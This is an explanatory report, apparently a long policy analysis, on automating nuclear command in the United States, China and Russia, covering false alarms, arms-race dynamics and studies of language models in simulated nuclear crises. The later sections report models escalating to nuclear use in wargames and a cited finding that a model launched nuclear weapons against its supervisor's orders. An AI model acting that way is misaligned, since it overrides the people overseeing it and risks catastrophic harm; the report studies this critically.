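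Russia's weak early-warning system is a better reason to automate. US satellites can usually report an ICBM launch within a minute or so, while Russia may have few working satellites and a gap in its radar coverage. It therefore has more need of ways to order a launch after an attack. But the two countries differ less than the name Dead Hand suggests, because the United States has prepared for the same emergency. It once had its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders, and it still has the E-6B aircraft for that purpose.

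Vaddi suggested that another kind of automation, using AI for small gains in accuracy or decision-making, might appeal more to the United States than to other nuclear states, because American planners have always looked for some advantage even in a general nuclear war. Both he and McGuire could be right, since Russia may have more use for a machine that passes on an order after its leaders are dead, while the United States may have more use for one that helps a president choose among targets.

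Perimeter's usefulness depends on how many weapons survive a first strike. Yesin warned that "we can only launch those missiles that will survive after the first attack". Russia could improve its chances of retaliating without automating more of the launch decision, by dispersing more mobile missiles or keeping more submarines at sea.

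## How does automation in one country press on the other two?

The American, Chinese and Russian programmes have separate histories, but each government builds with the other two in mind. If the United States gets better at tracking Chinese missile trucks, China has a reason to make its missiles ready to launch sooner. If Chinese missiles can launch sooner, American planners get less notice of an attack and may want to assess and decide faster. Russia has to plan for whatever the United States builds against either country. Public sources document what each country has built much better than why, and there is little evidence that any of the three automated a step in nuclear command because a rival had done so.

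### One round of the cycle

The round with the most evidence starts in Washington. The table separates what outsiders have observed or officials have said from what analysts infer.

| Link | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The United States improves tracking and missile defence | Plans for many more satellites, and the first money for Golden Dome | That the result could stop a weakened retaliation |
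| China prepares to launch sooner | New silos, warning satellites, radars and alert drills | That American sensors and interceptors are the main reason |
| The United States speeds up in turn | STRATCOM's stated wish to accelerate decisions with AI | That China's readiness is the reason |
| Russia reacts to the United States | Poseidon and Burevestnik, which Russia presents as answers to missile defence | That Russia would not have built them otherwise |
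| Russia reacts to China | Russian help with Chinese early warning, which is cooperation | Any change in Russia's own launch procedures |

According to Hui Zhang, China settled on the size of its new force about a decade before Trump announced the Golden Dome shield, so its silos are probably not a response to it. Older American defences and precision weapons may have influenced China's choice, and Golden Dome may influence later decisions about the force.

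A readier Chinese force would also leave Americans with less warning, even though its missiles would take just as long to reach the United States. While most Chinese warheads are in storage, American satellites have a chance of seeing soldiers mount them hours or days before a launch. A missile that stands loaded in its silo needs no such preparation, so the first sign of an attack could be its exhaust plume. American planners would then depend more on the sensors and software that assess a launch in its first minutes. This is an inference from how the two forces work, and so far it applies only to the few missiles that China seems to keep loaded.

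American officials have openly tied their plans to rivals' forces, but they were talking about warheads, not automation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes Pranay Vaddi, then at the National Security Council, saying in June 2024 that the United States might have to deploy more weapons "absent a change in the trajectory of adversary arsenals". The Biden administration's nuclear guidance, published that year, did not order an increase.

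With three countries, a step aimed at one rival also affects the other. CNAS calls the new three-sided order "more volatile" than the earlier one led by Washington and Moscow. A satellite that the United States buys because of China can also watch Russia, and Moscow cannot tell which country Washington bought it to watch. If Russia responds with more warheads and the United States matches them, China faces a larger American force without having done anything. The Federation of American Scientists expects such increases to make it harder to persuade Beijing to accept limits on its own forces.

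### What a satellite cannot count

Governments can most easily show restraint in things a rival can count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, let each country deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and own up to 800 launchers in all. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, which is one reason independent estimates of deployed warheads are higher. Each side could conduct up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

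The pandemic halted inspections under the treaty in 2020, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made them harder to restart. In early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry (measurements a missile transmits in flight), and the United States did the same in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a treaty limit on strategic weapons for the first time since 1972.

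Even without inspectors, Washington could learn a good deal from satellites and other intelligence. The State Department judged that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale after the suspension, although it may have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024.

The end of New START matters for automation because the United States and Russia each now have to expect more warheads. The treaty never restricted warning systems, software or launch procedures, so its end lifted no limits on automation. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads the two countries could add by "uploading", or putting stored warheads on missiles and bombers that have room for them.

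| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | Up to 400 more | About 400 more |
| Submarines | Realistically 400–500 more | 200–300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

American bombers could be loaded within days or weeks. The submarines would take many months, because each has to return to port. A full upload of the ICBMs would need staff and money that the delayed modernisation programme can hardly spare.

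Uploading would also make speed more valuable. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each silo. If the missile inside carries three warheads instead of one, the same two warheads destroy three times as many. The attack looks more worthwhile, and the defender loses three times as many warheads by waiting. Both effects strengthen the case for launching on warning, and therefore for software that assesses warnings faster.

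Officials and former officials in the United States and Russia already warn that the other country may upload warheads from its reserve. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, told a Senate committee that Russia could sprint ahead in uploading if Washington ignored Moscow's offer to keep to the treaty's limits. Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the end of the treaty on American readiness to draw on its own reserve, in an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). His remark shows Moscow's stated view of American intentions, which may differ from the actual ones.

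*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have expired in August. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

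Software is much harder to count than warheads. A silo takes months to dig and stays where it is, but a radar or command bunker could switch from fixed rules to a learning system from one day to the next and look the same from orbit. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. They are mainly concerned with far more advanced systems, but the difficulty is the same for a program that ranks missile warnings. They add that secret hacking could leave a government entering a confrontation unaware that its own systems are compromised. Two governments might then go to war because each thought it had a good chance of winning.

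When planners cannot measure a rival's software, they have to prepare for what they imagine it can do. Chinese military researchers, for example, have imagined the United States reaching a decision in 90 seconds, and the United States cannot disprove this with a photograph or an inspection.

Two countries can keep cutting the time they need to order a launch even if neither wants to be faster than the other. Suppose each needs ten minutes, tries to match the other, and believes the other is two minutes faster than it really is. If the first cuts its time to eight minutes, the second thinks the first needs only six and cuts its own time to six. The first then aims for four. In practice, the cuts would soon stop, because crews and missiles need some minutes whatever the software does. Matching a rival's speed makes sense for a government that fears the rival will strike first, but it gains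 nothing against a rival that only ever retaliates.

### How much trust does restraint need?

The payoffs in this game are invented for illustration and don't measure anything about the real countries. Each government either stays slow, which leaves time for checks, or speeds up.

| | All rivals stay slow | At least one rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Stay slow | 4 | 0 |
| Speed up | 3 | 2 |

Everyone does best if everyone stays slow, because nobody risks a hurried mistake. But a government that stays slow while a rival speeds up gets the worst result in the table, and speeding up insures against it. With one rival, who stays slow with probability p, staying slow is the better choice if:

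4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which gives p > 2/3, or about 67%

With two rivals who decide independently, both stay slow with probability p × p, so the condition becomes:

p² > 2/3, which gives p > 0.82, or about 82%

Suppose a government thinks each rival has a 75% chance of staying slow. With one rival, it expects a payoff of 3 from staying slow and 2.75 from speeding up, so it stays slow. With two rivals that decide independently, it expects 2.25 from staying slow and about 2.56 from speeding up, so it speeds up, even though it trusts each rival as much as before. If the two rivals always acted together, they would count as one, and the threshold for staying slow would return to 67%.

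The threshold also depends on how bad it is to stay slow while a rival speeds up. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, the required trust would fall to 50% with one rival and about 71% with two. A country with submarines that would survive an attack is in something like this position, since a faster opponent still could not disarm it.

This changes if speeding up is the better choice whatever the others do. Suppose a government that speeds up while its rivals stay slow gets 5 instead of 3. It then does better by speeding up even if it is certain that the others will not. All three speed up and get 2 each, though they would have had 4 each if all had stayed slow. More trust or better inspections would no longer help. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a penalty for speeding up or forces that gain nothing from a quick launch.

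A government that wants only to retaliate is probably in the situation where trust can work, because speed mainly helps it save its land-based missiles. A government that believes AI could make a disarming first strike possible might see a situation where speed is always an advantage. The most dangerous mistake would be to wrongly assume that a rival believes such a strike is possible.

### When conventional strikes reach nuclear forces

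A conventional war could also start the cycle, because nuclear and conventional forces are entangled. An air force that uses AI to find targets can strike more of them in a day but has less time to think about each one, and some targets may also serve nuclear forces.

About half of the launchers for China's DF-26 missile, for example, have a nuclear role. If American software found the launchers without identifying which were nuclear, and American forces destroyed five at random, the chance that all five were conventional would be about 3%. Even a correct label might be out of date by the time of the strike if a crew had swapped the warhead.

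Chinese leaders would then see that they were losing nuclear-capable missiles and would have to guess why. The United States might only want to protect its ships. But if Chinese leaders suspected the start of a disarming attack, they could load warheads, send more launchers out of their garrisons or prepare to fire. American satellites would detect some of this activity, and American officers might mistake it for preparations to strike first. Both governments would then face nuclear decisions they had not planned for.

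Sensors create the same problem in the other direction, because an attack on the satellites that warn American troops would also weaken the warning of a nuclear attack. Targeting software might rank a satellite or radar highly for its value in the conventional war and miss its nuclear role if nobody had entered that role in the database.

Speed makes such errors harder to correct. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that the proxy wars of the Cold War never led to a war between the great powers partly because leaders could talk to each other and had hours to decide. They expect AI to shorten that time, but their method does not estimate by how much.

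In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) also warns that autonomous weapons could attack nuclear infrastructure and prompt a nuclear response. He writes that India launched such an attack on Pakistan in 2025, but gives no source, and no nuclear retaliation followed.

Russia's restraint after the Ukrainian attacks on its radars and bombers also suggests that entanglement need not lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine has no nuclear arsenal, and the two attacks were a year apart, so Russian leaders had time to work out what was happening. Dozens of such strikes in one night by a nuclear power would be much harder to interpret.

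### Does automation make a threat more believable?

Besides fear, a leader might put a machine in charge of retaliation so that others take his threats seriously. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win, because only the other one can still swerve. A threat of nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because, like a collision, the war would also harm the side that made the threat. A computer would make the threat more believable because it would carry it out regardless of the harm.

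Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) with three survey experiments in Britain. They asked participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected such an attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is switched on.

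The two surveys of the public randomly assigned each person to one version. The September 2023 survey stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the February 2024 survey to make the test harder. In October 2024, they gave members of parliament (MPs) the milder wording, but showed every MP both versions in random order because a sample of 117 was too small to split.

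| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference, about 39% either way |
| Support for attacking Russian forces | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

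In the 2023 survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. Still, 42% to 47% supported defying the threat, depending on the version they read. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, a later summary for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest". That description is fair, though they give the rise in the perceived chance of nuclear use as over 13 points, slightly more than the study reports for 2023.

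The result for MPs is the most interesting and the least certain. The nine-point difference amounts to only about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. The p-value is about 0.02, so a difference this large would turn up about one time in 50 if automation had no effect. That implies a plausible range of very roughly 1 to 17 points. Automation is supposed to work by making a threat more credible, but the MPs did not think the automated threat was more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Either could be true, but the experiment tested neither.

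In the 2023 survey, the automated threat did not make people see Russia as significantly more threatening, want more military spending or become more attached to British nuclear weapons. This counts only somewhat against the idea that automation in one country encourages others to arm, because any nuclear threat pushed these attitudes so high that automation had little room to raise them.

The scenario also assumes that the system exists and is on, which a real government would find hardest to establish. Leaders dislike giving up control, so a rival may suspect a bluff. The country making the threat could hardly publish the code as proof, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automated threats work, a country can try to gain the same benefit by lying about having such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat does not have to be fully believed to have an effect. This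 is plausible, but the surveys did not vary how certain people were that the system was real.

The surveys also could not reproduce a crisis. The MPs had no classified briefing, no contact with allies and no responsibility for the result, and most of them would never make the decision. The surveys asked only British people about a Russian threat, so they provide little evidence of how Washington and Beijing would react to each other. They also covered only the target of the threat, so they cannot show whether any leader would accept the risk of switching on such a machine.

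The experiments give some support to the worry that a leader who is losing a conventional war might be tempted to automate his nuclear arsenal, or to claim that he had. If he did automate it and his opponent responded by automating too, a false alarm in either system could start a nuclear war that neither leader could stop.

### Is this an arms race?

Kimball writes that the three countries' armed forces "are racing to integrate AI tools" into their conventional and nuclear command systems. Kempkey and colleagues say that arms-race dynamics are "already observable" in military AI generally. The objection is that three countries can buy similar things at the same time without racing. In a race, they would be speeding up because of one another.

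Warheads come closest to meeting that test. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, apparently in large part because of the threat US capabilities pose to it. American and Russian behaviour fits less well. Russia stayed near the New START limits through three years without inspections of its bases, and the United States did not order an increase in 2024. Both countries are behind schedule in replacing their existing weapons. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein still described an arms race as "looming" and discussed what would restrain it.

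The evidence of a race to automate nuclear command is weaker still. Most of the known American and Russian work replaces old equipment or protects it better. China's new warning system looks like a response to American forces, but China is catching up, since the United States and Russia have had such systems for decades. The three countries' work on conventional military AI is much more like a race.

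The cycle can still be dangerous, because mistaken beliefs can drive it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat attempts to find and destroy a nuclear force, even with very advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues accept that fears of a first strike may be unjustified but think such fears could still make governments quick to launch nuclear weapons in a crisis. They also warn that American talk of a race to build superhuman AI could provoke China, which does not yet seem determined to race, into doing so. Their example concerns AI in general, but exaggerated claims about nuclear command could have the same effect.

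The evidence of a race would be stronger if a government had removed a human check or shortened a launch procedure soon after a rival did. The closest known case is the Chinese Rocket Force official praised for eliminating security measures that slowed command and control, but no public evidence links that decision to a change in American or Russian procedures.

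## Would automation make warning and decisions more reliable?

Competition to automate nuclear command would be less worrying if automation made warning and advice more accurate. Advocates expect software to separate real attacks from false alarms better than officers can, notice facts that people would miss, and give leaders calmer advice. Shanahan thinks speeding up nuclear decisions is more likely to harm stability than to help it, but accepts that AI might improve early warning and detect an opponent's weapons more consistently. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, list the usual arguments for language models: they process more information than people, work faster and may be less emotional.

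Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A program that recognises a missile's plume has little in common with a chatbot that suggests how to respond, and either could work well while the other failed.

### Three false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the computers that handled live warnings. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board, while officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, none of which had detected any missiles. The officers took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false, twice as long as Blair's timeline allows for assessment.

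Early on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and seconds later many more. SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines. But NORAD's screens showed no attack, the missile counts at different command posts did not match, and the sensors had detected nothing. Officers dismissed the alarm within minutes, but it happened again on 6 June. Engineers later traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to test the lines, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

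Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the sensors, but the computer gave the report its highest reliability rating. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the ground station near Moscow, told his superiors within minutes that it was a malfunction. He later said that he had not expected a real attack to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that colleagues watching the satellite's images could not see a launch. Soviet radars could not yet have detected any missiles when he reported the malfunction, but they continued to show nothing over the next quarter of an hour or so, which confirmed that he was right.

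In the two American cases, the satellites and radars were working properly. The faults were in the computers that processed or relayed their data, which officers discovered when they bypassed those computers and asked the sensor sites. In the Soviet case, the sensor gave a false reading and the computer confirmed it.

Simple automation could have prevented some of these false alarms. A program that reported missiles only when the sensor data contained them would have stopped the 1980 alarm without AI. A strict two-sensor rule would have held back the 1983 alarm until there had been time for a radar check. Petrov's argument about the five missiles would have been much harder to program, because it relied on an idea of how the United States would start a war. That idea could also have been wrong, since an attacker who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership might have fired only a few missiles.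 Petrov later said he had been only about half sure.

These cases are encouraging, but they do not prove that people are reliable. If officers wrongly believed 63% of false alarms, they would still judge three in a row correctly about one time in 20. Warning staff dismissed many lesser alarms in the same period, so the full sample is larger. But none of the three alarms came during a war or an acute crisis between the two countries, although relations were very tense in 1983. Petrov also could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him or ignored him.

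### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Officers had good reason to be sceptical, because attacks are much rarer than faults. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, it would produce:

real alarms = 1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

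chance that an alarm is real = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) = about 1%

The sensor is very good by most standards, yet 99 of its 100 alarms are false. A second, equally good sensor would help if an alarm counted only when both reported an attack on the same day. If their errors are independent, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, and both would detect a real attack 98% of the time. Over a million days, that gives 0.98 real joint alarms and 0.01 false ones, so about 99% of joint alarms would be real.

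As with the three algorithms in the American "dead hand" proposal, the result depends heavily on the errors being independent.

| Share of one sensor's false alarms that also appear on the other | Joint false alarms in a million days | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (coincidence only) | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1% | 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 9% |
| 100% | 100 | 1% |

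This is the argument for the American rule of dual phenomenology. Two infrared satellites looking at the same sunlit cloud would fall near the bottom row of the table.

The figures in the example are invented, and they assume better technology than existed at the time. In 1979 and 1980, which were unusually bad years, the American system had serious false alarms on three days, or about one day in 240. That is some 40 times the rate in the example.

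The chance of an attack also changes with events. In a severe crisis it might rise to one in 1,000 a day. An alarm from the single sensor would then be real about 91% of the time instead of 1%, even though the sensor had not changed. Warning teams are therefore right to consider the political situation when they assess an alarm. But if leaders are wrongly convinced that an enemy is about to strike, the same reasoning will lead them to believe a false alarm caused by a broken chip.

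A government can get better evidence by waiting. The United States and Russia have sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and Hayes points out that these would reduce doubt about whether anyone had used a nuclear weapon. A president who launched on warning would not have this evidence.

### What could AI add?

Better software could reduce a sensor's false alarms. If it cut them from one day in 10,000 to one in 100,000 without missing more attacks, the chance that a single sensor's alarm was real would rise from 1% to 9%. A second, independent sensor would raise that chance far more, so a government that wants to trust its warnings more should usually buy another kind of sensor before it buys better software.

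AI could also fuse the data from both sensors, an approach that interests Chinese engineers. A fusion program might detect weak signs of an attack that neither sensor would report on its own. But all the data would then pass through one program, so its mistakes would affect everything the officers see. If the sensors were fully independent but the program wrongly reported an attack on one day in 100,000, the chance that its alarm is real would fall from 99% back to 9%. The chance would stay above 50% only if the program gave a false alarm less than about once in a million days.

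In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors worked, but the computers displayed something other than what the sensors had detected. Officers were able to catch the errors because they could still check the sensors separately. Software that combines sensor data would be safer if it showed its combined estimate alongside each sensor's own report. Comparing the reports would delay officers somewhat in a real attack.

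It would also be very hard to show that such a program was reliable enough. Without a real attack to train on, engineers have to use missile tests, space launches and simulations. Testers who wanted to be 95% confident that a program falsely reported an attack less than once in a million days would need about three million days of operation without a false alarm, or more than 8,000 years. Simulations can shorten that time, but they test only for problems that somebody has thought of. The designers of the Soviet satellites had evidently not allowed for the sunlight that set off their false alarm.

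There are no real attacks to test ordinary warning software against either, but engineers can control changes to its rules. Under the 2011 American instruction, one office at STRATCOM strictly controls the warning system's design and procedures through review boards. Hayes interprets this as a way to stop uncoordinated changes from undermining the system. A board can examine a new rule, but retraining a learning system may change its behaviour in ways its makers cannot list, so each new version would need testing almost from scratch.

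Shanahan is more worried about many small programs than about one large one. He warns that if AI systems in intelligence, surveillance and planning feed one another, a minor error in one could spread through the rest and grow. An opponent could also plant the error. Officers at the end of the chain might take several matching reports for independent confirmation when all of them came from the same mistake.

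### Would people catch the machine's mistakes?

A human in the loop is a useful safeguard only if that person sometimes overrules the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

In a laboratory study, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. Some students also followed the aid's advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

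In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the national security task of identifying aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. If officers behave the same way, a short course on AI could make them worse at supervising it.

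These experiments show that the bias exists, but not how strong it would be in nuclear command. The participants were students and members of the public, who lacked warning officers' training, and none of them thought that a mistake would kill anyone. High stakes might make officers more careful, but Shanahan thinks people trust machines too much when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and they are under extreme stress. Petrov rejected a report that his computer had rated as highly reliable, but one case cannot show how most officers would act.

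Officers can also trust a machine too little. In the single-sensor example, an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time but would miss the only real attack. A test that counted only correct answers would give this officer a high score. Tests of people and software therefore have to measure missed attacks and false alarms separately, and planners have to decide how many of one they will accept to avoid the other.

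Rivera and colleagues describe how a leader with too much information and too little time may come to depend on an AI adviser and carry out its proposals with hardly any thought. The software would then in effect make the decisions, even though a person still approved every step. The danger depends partly on what the software would advise.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied this question by having language models play leaders in invented crises. In the earliest of these studies, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each control an imaginary country. Over 14 turns, each representing a day, every copy chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 runs in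 all.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear attacks made up between 0.13% and 0.21% of all actions. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per run in the scenario without an initial conflict. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions and once produced the justification "We have it! Let's use it." Aggression often rose suddenly, in ways the researchers could not predict.

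Newer models have replaced all five, so these rates are out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including GPT-4o and o1. Better reasoning did not remove the risk, and in some simulations a model launched nuclear weapons against its supervisor's orders.

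In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a strategy specialist at King's College London, tested three models that were much more capable than Rivera's. The models led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They played 21 games, 12 of which had an explicit deadline, for a total of 329 turns.

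| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as an alert, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

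Gemini deliberately chose one of the three all-out wars. The other two resulted from a rule Payne had included to represent accidents and misunderstandings, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes incorrectly describe these wars as GPT-5.2's choice. GPT-5.2 stopped short of choosing all-out war, but it had escalated so far that an accident could lead to it.

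GPT-5.2 also changed most when it faced a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out war. Payne concludes that a model can appear safe in one setting and behave very differently in another. He acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other differences between the scenarios may partly explain the change. The deadline also limited how many turns were left, not how long the models could think about each one, whereas the president would have only a few minutes to decide.

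The games give some reason to doubt that less emotional advice would be safer. Payne suggests that the models may use nuclear weapons more readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier work on wargames with human players, in which heavy use of computers made nuclear use more likely, perhaps because players felt the weight of their decisions less. Both explanations are speculative. Panic can also start a war, and a calm adviser might help a frightened leader.

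The models also failed to use their own warnings. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might be hiding preparations for a real strike. But it then predicted another threat, and the nuclear war began that turn. An AI adviser is not much help if it mentions the right danger in a long analysis and then recommends ignoring it.

### Does the same question get the same answer?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, used multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy instead of a game. It tested eight models from American and Chinese companies. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences. They put every prompt to each model five times, for a total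 of 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Together, the two nuclear options ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. A model that picked at random would have chosen them 40% of the time.

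The table shows how often each model gave the same answer to an escalation prompt all five times, and how often its five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options.

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
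| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

For about a quarter of the prompts, an officer who asked the same question five times would have received both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. Some of this variation comes from a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. A military user could turn it down and get the same reply more often, but that would only hide how close the model was to recommending something else. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistency does not guarantee restraint.

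Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The increase was 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also mention a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

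The choice of country had a larger effect. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. The researchers read a small sample of answers closely, and a quarter of those written for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

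All three of the models Payne tested and at least six of the eight in the benchmark now have successors, which may produce different results. A military buyer would therefore have to repeat such tests with every new version.

### How far do the simulations apply to real command systems?

A reader of the two recent studies might wonder why nuclear use was nearly universal in Payne's games but so rare in the benchmark. Repetition explains part of it. An average game contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one would be:

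1 − 0.98³¹ = about 47%

That is still only half of the 95% that Payne found. The rules of his game probably explain much of the difference. Each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Escalation therefore helped a model win, and restrained models usually lost. Real leaders do not automatically gain territory by escalating further than an opponent, and they have to face the consequences.

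Critics can fairly object that such games reveal little about nuclear command. The simulated leaders had no generals, allies or intelligence services, and the researchers wrote the rules, the instructions and the list of actions. Rivera and colleagues say that different instructions could have made their models safer or more aggressive. Multiple-choice questions can force an unnatural answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, mostly to combine options or attach conditions to them. Shanahan argues that no existing simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

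Payne replies that nobody is proposing to let language models decide on nuclear war, and that he deliberately made the scenarios artificial. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, so they need to know how it reasons about escalation. Models can also play thousands of games that would be too expensive to run with people, though he admits that his 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Jensen and colleagues oppose using language models for nuclear decisions but expect them to influence the assessments and options that leaders receive.

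The reply is stronger against the rates of nuclear use, which depend so much on the rules that they should not count as forecasts of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The inconsistency matters more because it appeared when the question and the facts stayed the same, so the invented crisis cannot explain it. A military buyer can also test for it using its own instructions, documents and software.

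None of the three main studies measured how people respond to the models' advice. A commander might recognize a reckless recommendation and ignore it, or follow it because it was fluent and arrived at a bad moment. Jensen and colleagues list this interaction as a subject for future research, along with collecting experts' answers to the questions the models were asked. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether the models are less consistent than the people they would advise.

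## What holds the three governments back?

Researchers do not yet know whether language models would give leaders worse advice than their own officers do, but the three governments have reasons to keep machines out of launch decisions either way. Leaders want to stay in charge, commanders are wary of equipment they cannot fully test, and both worry about hackers. The governments have also made promises to each other and to the rest of the world, though these are hard to verify.

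### Brakes inside each state

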